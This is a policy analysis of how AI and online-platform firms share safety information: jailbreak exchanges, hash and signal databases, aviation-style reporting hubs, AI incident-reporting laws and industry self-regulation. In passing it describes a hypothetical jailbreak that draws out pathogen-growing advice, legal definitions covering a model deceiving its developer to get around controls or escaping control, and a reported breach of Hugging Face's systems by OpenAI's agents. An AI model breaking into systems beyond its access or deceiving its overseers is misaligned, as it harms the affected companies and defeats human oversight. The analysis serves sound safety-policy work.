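The Frontier Model Forum's March 2025 agreement covers information about vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks; capabilities of concern, such as helping with biological weapons; and threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. Members sharing information about a threat can include who might be responsible, the route of attack and its technical traces.

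The Frontier Model Forum argues that this narrow scope brings together the teams that work on these problems and spares them irrelevant reports. The scope also makes the exchange easier for lawyers to approve, though antitrust worries have still limited what members discuss about distillation.

The Forum has published these categories but not a detailed procedure, so this example is partly hypothetical. A developer's testers find a series of prompts that makes its model explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. The developer confirms that the finding counts as a vulnerability, then records the prompts, the conditions in which they work and any fix it has found, leaving out its release plans. It sends this record to the other members through the Forum's secure channel.

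Each recipient tries the prompts on its own models. If the prompts work, the recipient can block them, add them to its safety tests or create training examples that teach a model to refuse. The Forum's description of the agreement includes no duty to fix the fault or to tell the sender what happened. A regulator that wants to know whether the warning helped therefore has to ask the recipients.

Sharing a jailbreak is riskier than sharing a hash, but it does little to help rivals build a more capable model. The main commercial risk to the sender is that a rival will tell a customer about the failure, and an agreement can forbid that.

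### What members must give

None of the three exchanges has announced a minimum contribution. Lantern comes closest: it expects members to contribute regularly by sharing signals, commenting on other companies' signals or reporting what they did with them, but it gives new members time to reach this standard. In 2025, 23 of the 31 companies met it, up from 12 the year before, but only 15 shared any signals.

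Some of the other 16 had good reasons. Three of Lantern's members are financial institutions, which could receive signals but not share them during the trial through which they joined, and one company joined in late December. But the published figures do not show whether a company found no abuse or found it and did not share the details.

The same question applies to GIFCT. Its 2025 report lists 23 services and companies that use the hash database or are connecting to it, and some of the 23 share an owner. None of that year's seven new members is on the list. They may have joined for other benefits, such as warnings about attacks, or may still be preparing to connect. GIFCT does not publish how many hashes each member adds.

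An exchange could discourage free-riding by making access depend on contribution. In the two-company game without the bonus, a company withholds because it can still gain 3 from what its rival shares. If withholding means losing access, the company nets 1 inside the exchange and nothing outside it, so it shares.

The threat of exclusion works only if a company needs what the others send. Allison-Hope and colleagues found that large companies used GIFCT's database mainly as a "source of tips and signals" to supplement their own much bigger efforts, while small companies depended on it heavily. The threat is therefore weakest against the companies with the most to share. It also doesn't work on a company whose leader doesn't want to take part. X left GIFCT in 2025, and the other members had no power to keep it. GIFCT said X left to focus on its internal safety work.

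Cutting a company off from the exchange leaves its users less protected, so members that contribute little or stop paying should still receive urgent warnings. The exchange can reserve more detailed material, such as collections of jailbreaks, for members that contribute. Comments on other companies' material should count as contributions, so that small members with few findings of their own can qualify.

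The exchange should judge how much a company shares relative to how much it knows. Suppose a large platform makes 1,000 relevant findings in a year and shares 100, while a small one makes 10 and shares nine. The large platform shares about 11 times as many, yet it withholds 90% of its findings. Rewarding volume would also encourage companies to upload thousands of easily produced hashes instead of the results of a few difficult investigations.

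### Hiding the sender and limiting the recipient

A company may be more willing to report a failure if its rivals can't tell whose failure it was. The Tech Coalition publishes Lantern's statistics only as combined totals, so outsiders can't link them to a particular company. But members can benefit from knowing who sent a signal. Meta once shared details of Nigerian accounts involved in sextortion, in which a blackmailer threatens to publish intimate images. Snap then discussed the context with Meta on a call and added its own findings.

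An exchange's staff can replace the sender's name with a code and pass questions and answers between the sender and recipients. The sender can still identify itself if it chooses. The code protects a company better among GIFCT's 39 members than among the Forum's six, where a recipient would have only five possible senders to consider and might recognise a model by its writing style.

The Forum therefore has to rely more on limiting how recipients use the information. Its agreement permits nine uses, all for safety or security: detecting threats, monitoring for misuse, testing models, strengthening safeguards, finding weaknesses in a company's own systems, preparing for incidents, safety research, internal safety policies, and developing models more safely. The last is the hardest to police. It allows a company to create training data that corrects a known safety gap, and a model with fewer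 gaps may also sell better. That side effect is acceptable, but using a rival's jailbreaks to improve a model's general abilities would break the agreement. The Forum has not said how it would detect such a breach or what the penalty would be.

GIFCT and Lantern focus more on how recipients treat the people whose data is shared. BSR's *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program* recommended technical barriers for Lantern, such as blocking bulk downloads and limiting how long the database keeps personal data. These barriers also protect the sender's commercial interests, because a rival that can check only one suspect at a time cannot easily copy the whole collection for another purpose.

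### What the published results leave out

| Exchange | Latest results | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| GIFCT, 2025 | About 123,500 hashes added; 14 incident activations; seven new members | Matches and removals that followed; each member's contribution |
| Lantern, 2025 | 983,602 signals; action against at least 31,504 accounts, 27,646 links and 17,778 pieces of content | Each member's contribution; mistaken actions |
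| Frontier Model Forum, first year | Members exchanged jailbreak collections and safety protocols | Any count of exchanges, or of faults that members fixed |

GIFCT's total counts hashes, or digital fingerprints, and one video can have many. By the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes but only 408,000 distinct images, videos and documents, roughly six hashes for each. A single killing in Udaipur, India, in 2022 accounts for 119,764 hashes, nearly as many as the whole database gained in 2025. The number of distinct items has grown far more slowly than the number of hashes, from about 390,000 at the end of 2023. Hashes of edited copies are useful because people who spread such videos often alter them to avoid detection, but counting them makes the database look broader than it is.

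The number of activations, 14, depends partly on how many attacks happened and partly on how GIFCT defines an incident. GIFCT activated its response framework five times in 2024, but in September 2025 it revised the framework to cover a wider range of harms. Only two of the 14 activations, for attacks in Finland and Russia, let members share hashes of footage filmed by the attacker. To judge the response, an official would need to know how quickly the first hash reached other members and how quickly they removed copies.

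Lantern publishes more about what happens after members share signals, and the results are mixed. Members shared more than three times as many signals in 2025 as in 2024, and the number of companies reporting outcomes rose from 10 to 26. But the number of accounts they acted against fell by 69%, from 102,082 to 31,504.

One likely reason is that members shared far fewer account details, down from 52,761 in 2024 to 6,941 in 2025, while links and hashes rose sharply. The Tech Coalition wants to reverse this decline and encourage members to share more recent information, because other companies have often already dealt with old cases. It also warns that changes in how companies record outcomes affect the figures, and that the totals are a minimum because reporting is voluntary. The fall therefore does not prove that Lantern became less effective.

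Cumulative totals can hide such a change. The Tech Coalition's *Tech industry more than doubles child safety improvements in 2025* (2026) highlights more than 350,000 enforcement actions taken through Lantern since 2023, but about 69% of them date from 2024.

Even an accurate count of banned accounts would not show how much harm Lantern prevented, because a banned abuser may open another account the next day. Individual cases give better evidence, but Lantern's effect can still be hard to isolate. In Brazil, police rescued an infant from suspected abuse after Meta reported the case to NCMEC and shared signals through Lantern. The police might have acted on Meta's report alone, but Lantern more clearly helped Discord and MEGA find related accounts.

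The Forum has published the least. It reports that shared information led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but gives no figures or examples that an outsider could check. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a review of OpenAI's reporting practices, found it unclear exactly how members used the agreement. The Forum could publish three figures each year without helping an attacker: how many weaknesses its members shared, how many affected more than one company, and how many the recipients fixed.

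### When one company's mistake spreads

An exchange can spread one company's mistake to its other members. Suppose a platform mislabels a news report about a bombing as terrorist propaganda and shares its hash. If 20 other platforms trust the label, they all remove the report, and the journalist may never learn why. A mistaken signal about an account could do more damage, because Lantern now includes payment companies and an innocent person might lose the ability to receive money.

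Disagreement over what counts as terrorism makes such mistakes more likely. GIFCT's database at first covered only groups on a United Nations list of organisations linked to al-Qaeda and the Islamic State. Allison-Hope and colleagues warned that this focus could lead to discrimination against Muslims. They also spoke to political activists who had faced restrictions because their posts used certain terms or named certain organisations. In July 2020, civil society groups had written to GIFCT about the database's growing scope, a persistent lack of transparency, and the risk that government involvement would lead to censorship. CDT (2020), a US digital rights organisation, published the letter.

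GIFCT has since added categories based on what the content does, regardless of which group made it. These categories reduce the bias of the original list but require more judgement. About three-quarters of the hashes with these labels are marked as glorifying terrorist acts, and reviewers can disagree much more easily about what counts as glorification than about whether a group is on a list.

The 2021 assessment proposed several safeguards. A person, and ideally two, would check each item before a company added its hash. Every company using the database would let users appeal. If enough members disputed a hash, the database would block it until somebody reviewed it. Nearly everyone the researchers consulted also agreed that outsiders should check the database.

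In *HRIA Response Letter by Nick Rasmussen*, GIFCT's executive director replied to all 47 recommendations (Rasmussen, 2021). He said that GIFCT already barred governments from adding hashes directly and had told members that use the database to offer appeals. His list for significant progress within six to 12 months included a human rights policy and a process for expelling members that broke their commitments. His list for later consideration included human review before upload, outside checks, access for researchers and compulsory disclosure by members. Both lists included a plan to develop measures of how companies use the database.

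GIFCT has since adopted the human rights policy, trained members and enlarged its board. But the only human review described in its 2025 report happens after a match, and the report mentions no outside check of the hashes. GIFCT has generally moved faster on changes that require little of its members than on those that would expose their decisions.

Some of the delay arises because a hash doesn't show what the original file contained. An auditor needs the file too, and companies often have to delete it. Allison-Hope and colleagues noted that US law lets companies keep most removed content for only 90 days unless the authorities ask for it.

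Members could catch errors themselves, but they rarely record feedback. About 2% of GIFCT's hashes have feedback from another member, and nearly all of it agrees with the label. That may mean the hashes are labelled accurately, or that members comment mainly on easy cases.

Companies removed 44,210 signals from Lantern in 2025, some because they had expired and others because they no longer met the rules. The Tech Coalition keeps only the date and type of each removed signal, so it cannot tell how many of them were mistaken. An exchange should record why each signal is removed and, when the sender withdraws a signal as wrong, alert every company that acted on it.

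An outside auditor would only need to check a sample. Suppose GIFCT required members to keep the originals of newly shared items for 60 days, and the auditor checked a random 400 of them. If eight were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 2%, and the true rate would probably be between 1% and 4%. That would be precise enough to show whether the database had a serious problem. For child abuse images, the auditor would have to be an organisation that is legally allowed to view them.

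### Figures an official should demand

An exchange can collect most of these figures from its members each year. It can give the official each company's results in confidence and publish the totals.

- **Share of findings passed on:** how many relevant findings each member made, and how many it shared. An auditor should check a sample of the member's internal records.
- **Concentration:** what proportion of the useful material came from the three largest contributors, and how many members only received.
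- **New discoveries:** how often a signal led a recipient to an account, file or model weakness that it did not already know about.
- **Speed:** the typical time from discovery to sharing, and from sharing to a ban, removal or fix.
- **Errors:** the error rate in an independent random sample, the number of successful appeals, and how many recipients corrected their own decisions afterwards.
- **Access:** how many companies of each size applied, joined, gave up or were refused, with the reasons.

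## Routing safety lessons through a regulator

An information exchange helps only the companies that join it and keep sharing. X left GIFCT, and 16 of Lantern's 31 members shared no signals in 2025. A regulator can fill these gaps by acting as a hub. Each company reports to the regulator, which removes the names, works out the lesson and passes it to every company that could use it. Rivals don't have to trust one another, because they don't deal with each other directly. The risk under competition law is also lower when the law requires companies to report, because they are not making an agreement with their competitors.

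The designer of a hub has to decide what triggers a report and how soon it is due. A broad trigger brings in near misses but also many trivial reports. If the deadline is short, warnings arrive early, but few of the reports explain what went wrong. The designer also has to decide who may see the company's name, whether companies that report promptly get any protection, and who receives the lesson. Lawmakers writing AI rules have paid the least attention to this last choice, although it determines whether a report helps anyone outside government.

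### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a ridge west of Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had been discussing how low their clearance allowed them to descend. About six weeks earlier, United Airlines had an incident that foreshadowed the crash. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* says United shared the warning only within the company. *Secret is safe*, an article from AOPA, an American pilots' association, says instead that United told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that approach clearances were confusing its crews, and that the FAA didn't know what to do with the information. In both accounts, nobody passed the lesson on to other airlines in time.

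The FAA, which makes and enforces aviation rules, opened a reporting programme in 1975. It received no reports in six months, according to AOPA, and the pilots' union said reports could not go to the FAA. NASA, which researches aviation but cannot punish pilots, took over receiving the reports in April 1976. The FAA still pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and NASA runs it.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) takes voluntary reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew about anything they consider unsafe, whether or not anyone broke a rule. Two analysts read each report within five working days. If it describes an urgent hazard, they send an alert, without names, to an organisation that can fix it. They may also telephone the person who made the report to ask what happened. They then return the part of the form that carries the person's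 name, as proof of reporting, and destroy the original report. A selection of the reports goes into a public database, and a monthly newsletter presents some of them as lessons.

Reporting a violation within 10 days also protects pilots from penalties. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. This protection applies only if the violation was unintentional and the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. It does not cover accidents, crimes or evidence that the pilot is unqualified. A separate regulation, quoted by NASA (2016), bars the FAA from using the reports in enforcement except where they concern accidents or crimes.

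ASRS received about 106,000 reports in 2023. By the end of that year it had sent 7,436 alerts in total, roughly one for every 278 reports it had received. One alert led Los Angeles airport to enlarge and move a painted marking that pilots could mistake for part of a usable taxiway. Another concerned a solar power plant in the California desert whose mirrors dazzled pilots. The FAA had approved the plant, but the plant's operators repositioned the mirrors after the reports. NASA says the system has never revealed the identity of anyone who reported to it.

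These accounts come from the people who run ASRS and from pilots who benefit from it, and they give the number of reports and alerts, not of crashes prevented. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports about a hazard doesn't show how common it is. But immunity is probably not the only reason people file reports. AOPA found that about 42% of reports involve no violation, so the people who sent them had no penalty to avoid. They presumably expected somebody to read the report and act on it.

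### What AI and social media lack

Pilots value immunity because the FAA can take away their licences. An AI developer doesn't need a licence to train a model and is bound by few safety rules, so immunity from them is worth little. It has more to fear from customers, rivals and private lawsuits. A hub for AI would therefore need something ASRS lacks, such as a law that stops plaintiffs from using near-miss reports as evidence. Plaintiffs could still obtain the company's own records of the event, so the law would not hide the facts from a court.

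A hub for frontier AI would also find it harder to hide who sent a report. ASRS can conceal one pilot among many thousands, but a hub like the Frontier Model Forum's exchange would have only a few possible senders. If it described an AI agent that broke into a company hosting other developers' models, most readers would guess which developer was involved. The hub could describe only the method of attack and the defence, or it could wait until it had several similar reports to combine, which would protect the sender better but delay the warning.

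Airlines share airports, charts and radio phrases, so one correction can help all of them. AI models differ, and a jailbreak that works on one may fail on another, so the hub would need engineers who could test a reported weakness on several models before issuing a warning. The staff need not be large. ASRS had 28 full-time and part-time employees and received more than 90,000 reports a year when AOPA described it.

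Another difficulty is that attackers could use a public database of working jailbreaks. The hub could send the technical details to developers' security teams and publish a general description once they had fixed the fault.

On social media, a hub is better suited to sharing offenders' general tactics than warnings about individual accounts. It could tell every platform that offenders have started using a particular game feature to move children into private chats. But a warning about one offender's account would be of little use if the hub removed the name. Such warnings also lose value within hours, so platforms should share them directly through an exchange such as Lantern.

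Perhaps the most important difference is that ASRS takes reports from individuals, so a pilot can report without asking the airline. The new AI laws mainly require reports from companies, whose leaders and lawyers decide what to say. If a chief executive doesn't want to cooperate, an engineer who is protected from dismissal and can report a near miss directly would be a better source than the company.

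### Reporting laws for AI

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the text published by Counsel Stack, a legal database, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

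The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. That period begins when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March, which brought some key definitions closer to California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley. The law will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk guidance.

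Both laws define a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it kills or injures somebody. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An incident can count without harm only if a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

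OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in summer 2026. If both laws had been in force, OpenAI might not have had to report the breach under either, because no one is known to have been hurt. It would have had to report only if the agents had also deceived the company in the way the laws describe. Other developers could learn from such a breach, but a hub that collected only the reports these laws require might not have received a report of it.

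Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July with two more sponsors from each party. The bill would cover more incidents. Developers would have 72 hours to report theft of model weights or loss of control to the Department of Commerce, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach, though the bill does not define "loss of control", so a company could dispute whether an incident counts. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that the breach had prompted Representative Suhas Subramanyam to seek added wording on containing models.

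The bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). None of the 11 AI bills that committees did approve over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). HB9925 would stop states from imposing their own incident-reporting duties on frontier developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) names the California and New York laws, and one in Illinois, as its targets.

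All three American texts use the same computing threshold, which may not cover some dangerous models. A developer that finds a more efficient training method can build a more capable model with fewer operations, and so may stay below the threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the threshold but not lower it.

The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models must report serious incidents, and possible ways to correct them, "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. The duty has applied since August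 2025, and the Commission has had the power to fine these developers since August 2026. The Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules.

### Where the reports go

None of these laws requires officials to warn other developers. California's officials may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, and New York's may pass them to other government bodies. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could also choose to receive them. The EU requires companies to suggest corrective measures, which would be useful to rivals, but does not require the AI Office to pass them on.

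Other companies will have to rely mainly on yearly summaries. California's first is due on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*), and New York's a year later. Both must leave out names and anything that would reveal trade secrets or weaken a developer's cybersecurity. CalMatters (2025) pointed out that readers of California's summary will not learn which models pose a threat.

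Summaries can be useful without names, as those from the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) are. The delay is a bigger problem. If a Californian developer reports an incident in mid-January 2027, the state does not have to include it in a summary until January 2028. By then, rivals may have released several models with the same fault.

The reports may also contain too little to learn from. California and New York ask for the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. They do not ask for the cause or the remedy. New York's office can include in its yearly report any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so it could ask developers for the cause and remedy and publish the lesson. A state could also require a second report after, say, 60 days, once the developer has had time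 to investigate.

### Notices that compel answers

Incident laws apply only after something has gone wrong, but Australia's eSafety Commissioner can question companies at any time about how they meet the government's basic expectations for online safety. It sends rival platforms similar questions, so it can compare their answers, as it did in 2022 with the response times of Snap and Microsoft. In July 2024 it told companies including Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft to report every six months for two years, which can show whether they improve.

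eSafety has also enforced these notices against an unwilling company, though slowly. In October 2023 it fined X A$610,500 for failing to answer questions properly about child sexual abuse material. X argued that the notice had been addressed to Twitter, which no longer existed as a separate company after a merger. The Federal Court rejected this argument a year later, and X lost an appeal in 2025, more than two years after eSafety first asked the questions.

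eSafety publishes much of what it learns and names the companies. Any platform can therefore see which rivals look for known abuse images and which parts of their services they leave unchecked. Naming them puts pressure on the slowest, but it gives companies a reason to admit as little as the law allows. ASRS accepts the opposite trade: it gets franker accounts because it gives up the chance to embarrass anyone. The published answers also tend to show that a company uses a tool, not how another company could build it.

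The UK regulator, Ofcom, has similar powers under the Online Safety Act 2023. It can demand the information it needs for its online-safety work and require a company to name a senior manager responsible for the answer. Failing to comply can be a crime, and Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Under older rules for video platforms, it fined TikTok £1.875 million in 2024 for supplying inaccurate information about its parental controls. Ofcom had wanted the information for a public report on how platforms protect children, so the error also made it harder for parents and competitors to compare TikTok with other platforms.

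UK law restricts what Ofcom can disclose about a particular business without that business's consent, although Ofcom can publish information when its work requires it. Other companies therefore learn lessons mostly through Ofcom's research and the measures it recommends in its codes.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Deadline | Whether lessons reach other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | 15 days | Only through a yearly anonymous summary, from January 2027 |
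| New York's RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Only through a yearly anonymous summary, from January 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | 72 hours | Yearly anonymous summary for Congress and the president |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Without undue delay | No duty to pass them on |
| eSafety notices | In force | Set in each notice | Yes, through public reports that name companies |
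| Ofcom's information powers | In force | Set in each notice | Partly, through research and codes |

### How large a penalty has to be

A company that gains by staying silent will report only if the expected penalty for silence exceeds that gain. In the two-company game, the gain is 2. If the regulator has a chance q of discovering the silence and then imposes a penalty F, q × F must therefore exceed 2. The penalty must be above 8 if the chance of detection is 25%, and above 20 if it is 10%.

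If a developer expects to lose $20 million in sales by reporting an incident, and has a 25% chance of being caught if it doesn't, only a penalty above $80 million would change its decision. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, according to law firm Fisher Phillips' summary, *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. At the same odds, that would deter only a company that gained less than $250,000 by not reporting. New York can impose $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, but only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents but don't face these penalties.

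The FRONTIER Act's maximum penalty is also $1 million, but each day that a developer failed to report an incident would count as a separate violation. If a developer hid an incident for 100 days, a court could impose up to $100 million, and the full amount would be enough in this example. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

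These calculations leave out the embarrassment of being caught, which might hurt a well-known developer more than California's fine. They also treat the chance of detection as fixed, but a regulator can often raise it more easily than a legislature can raise the fine. If the chance rose from 25% to 80%, the penalty needed in the example would fall from $80 million to $25 million.

A regulator is most likely to learn of unreported incidents from employees, because they know about incidents that leave no trace outside the company. California protects some employees who report serious risks, though the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear what consequences their reports will have. The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public report incidents but would not protect employees who do so. However, it would require large developers to hire an independent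 auditor every year and give the auditor access to their records. A regulator could ask the auditor to look for incidents the company had not reported.

Protecting companies that report also reduces the penalty needed to deter withholding. If confidentiality halved what a company lost by reporting, the company would gain 1 instead of 2 by withholding, and at a 25% chance of detection any penalty above 4 would be enough.

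### Whether compulsion makes companies say less

Companies object that a duty to report will end the frank exchanges they already have. In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum argues that the value of sharing "erodes quickly" if companies fear it will expose them to penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. It warns against rules that could require a company to report simply because it took part in an exchange.

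The wording of the new laws could discourage companies from accepting warnings from each other. Suppose one developer finds evidence that someone has stolen a rival's model weights, and warns the rival through the Forum. Under the FRONTIER Act, the warning might give the rival enough facts to start its 72-hour clock, so a cautious legal department might prefer not to receive it. Congress could prevent this by giving companies time to check a rival's warning before the clock starts, with a firm limit of a few days.

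The Forum also worries that deadlines produce unreliable reports when they assume a company has already found the cause of an incident. The American laws mostly avoid this problem because they require only a short description, which the company can amend. The Forum has better grounds for warning that a reporting duty doesn't give officials the ability to respond. According to AOPA, the FAA had the information that might have prevented the TWA crash but didn't know what to do with it.

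The brief mentions lessons from aviation and nuclear energy but gives no example of a reporting duty that reduced voluntary sharing. The closest aviation comes to an example is the FAA's first reporting programme, which was voluntary and received no reports in six months. Its failure suggests that people stay silent when they have a choice and whoever receives the reports can punish them. It does not show that requiring reports of serious events stops people from volunteering reports of lesser ones.

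Aviation has both compulsory and voluntary reporting. Aircraft operators in the United States must report accidents and certain serious incidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. Over the decades that this duty has applied, voluntary reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) rose from about 400 a month to more than 8,800. This shows that frank voluntary reporting can survive alongside compulsory reporting when different bodies receive the reports and the law limits how the enforcer can use the voluntary ones. It doesn't prove that compulsion does no harm, because online forms and reports forwarded from airlines' own programmes probably explain some of the growth.

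The AI laws do not yet separate these roles. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce official who received incident reports would also write the rules, and state attorneys general could receive the reports and then sue the companies that sent them. New York's office must consider passing reports to the state's attorney general, who can seek penalties. California comes closer to the aviation model because it sends reports to an emergency agency, but its reporting rules do not guarantee leniency for companies that report promptly.

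The damage compulsion could do also depends on how much companies already share. Australia's regulator risked little by compelling answers, because platforms had not answered its questions clearly until the law required them to. In AI, the Forum's members signed their agreement nine months before SB 53 took effect, so the Forum could publish how many weaknesses they exchanged each month before and after the law began to apply. Its objection would be stronger if the number fell sharply in early 2026 and weaker if it held steady or rose.

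A government that wanted both kinds of report could leave serious incidents with the enforcing agency and send near misses to a separate technical body. That body would accept reports from engineers as well as companies, and the law would bar the use of these reports in enforcement unless they concerned actual harm, a crime or deliberate concealment. Its analysts could follow ASRS in reading each report within five working days, then send an anonymized warning to every frontier developer, including those outside the Forum.

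Developers might still ignore the warning. ASRS cannot make anyone act on an alert and depends on airports, airlines and the FAA to respond. An AI regulator could go further by requiring every developer, even one whose chief executive refuses to speak to a rival, to state within 30 days whether its models have the same fault and what it has done about it.

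## Using codes of practice with a legal fallback

Regulators can order companies to report incidents, but the companies usually know more than regulators about preventing them. A regulator can use that knowledge by inviting rival companies to write common rules, called a code of practice. To stop the companies from refusing or writing weak rules, the regulator also needs a legal fallback, a rule that takes effect if they can't agree or their draft isn't good enough.

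### The four steps

The regulator first sets a goal and leaves the method to the companies. For example, it might want any frontier AI developer that finds a jailbreak that gets a model to help with biological weapons to warn every other developer within three days. The companies know better than the regulator who should receive the warning and how to keep it secure.

Next, the regulator invites companies to draft a code by a fixed date. It should insist that small developers and companies outside the Frontier Model Forum have a say, or the largest companies will write the rules for everyone.

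The regulator then judges the draft against criteria it published at the start. It might ask whether the draft covers every developer above a stated level of capability, and whether an outsider could tell if a company had complied. Publishing the criteria helps companies write an acceptable draft and makes it easier for the regulator to defend a rejection in court.

If the draft falls short, the regulator imposes its own standard. It should publish an outline of that standard with the invitation, so that companies know what will happen if they refuse and the regulator doesn't have to start drafting it only after talks fail.

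In the two-company game without the bonus, a company gains 2 by withholding, whatever its rival does. A company that rejects the code has a chance r of ending up under the regulator's standard. It then has to share anyway, which loses it the 2, and it loses a further k through stricter terms or closer inspection. Rejecting the code therefore loses the company r(2 + k) on average, while accepting it loses 2.

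If k is 1, the company does better by accepting the code when r is above two-thirds, but if k is 0, it gains nothing by accepting, even if the standard is certain to follow. The fallback must therefore be somewhat more demanding than a good draft. The calculation is the same whether or not the rival cooperates, so the method can work even when companies distrust one another.

### The nuclear operators' institute

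In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, treats INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation. The operators were hostages of each other because an accident at the worst plant could turn the public against all of them.

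They also had a direct financial interest in one another's safety. Devanney, in *Why is INPO far more effective*, points to the Price-Anderson Act, which makes plant owners share the cost of a large accident. He adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

INPO's teams include staff from other operators and assess each plant about every two years. Competitors also help one another between visits. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes an Exelon manager who, with his bosses' support, spent a week advising a plant owned by Entergy, a competitor. INPO keeps its reports confidential, but according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, its ratings affect a plant's insurance premiums. If managers don't respond, INPO can take its concerns to the company's board.

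It did so at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found that performance was declining and told the chief executive of Philadelphia Electric, which ran the plant. A year later they gave the plant their lowest rating. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the chief executive and met him, but the company's managers remained defensive. On 31 March 1987 the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators had been sleeping on shift.

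Even then, the company's executives blamed the plant's staff and at first refused to show INPO their internal investigation. In January 1988 Pate wrote to the board, calling the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He asked the company to give his letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin, the company's president, forwarded the letter to the NRC with a reply accepting full responsibility (Austin, 1988), and resigned five days later.

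INPO had warned the company for more than two years before the shutdown, but peer pressure alone had not persuaded its unwilling leaders to change. The NRC could close the plant, but INPO had the evidence that the trouble began at head office, and took it to people who could replace the managers.

AI developers could copy parts of this arrangement. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, only 26 companies owned nuclear plants when a US commission considered a similar body for oil drilling. There are even fewer frontier AI developers. But an AI version of INPO should employ its own inspectors, because an inspector from a rival developer could learn a great deal that would help it win customers. There was little risk of this among power companies, which faced limited competition.

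### The chemical industry's programme

The chemical industry also acted after a disaster. In 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. In 1989 the US Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Companies assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

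In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme had reduced pollution. They used the toxic emissions that US plants must report to the government, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity, counting a pound of the most toxic chemical 5,000 times as much as a pound of the least toxic. They then compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business, and measured how the difference changed from year to year.

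Members of Responsible Care improved no faster than non-members. In some calculations they improved more slowly, but the difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies. Companies that polluted more than similar ones were more likely to be members. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so anyone who looked only at members' progress could easily have credited the programme with the improvement.

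The study is limited because members may have reported their early emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier at the start, and may have improved in ways the emissions data did not capture, such as preventing accidents. But a later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), reached a harsher conclusion. It examined 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and used statistical methods to allow for companies choosing whether to join. It estimated that membership raised a plant's weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

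King and Lenox suggest that membership gave poor performers a "smoke screen". When every member can display the same badge, outsiders find it harder to tell which companies deserve pressure. They contrast this with INPO, which had what Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They also note that competition law often limits how far a trade association can punish its members, which is another reason to leave penalties to a regulator.

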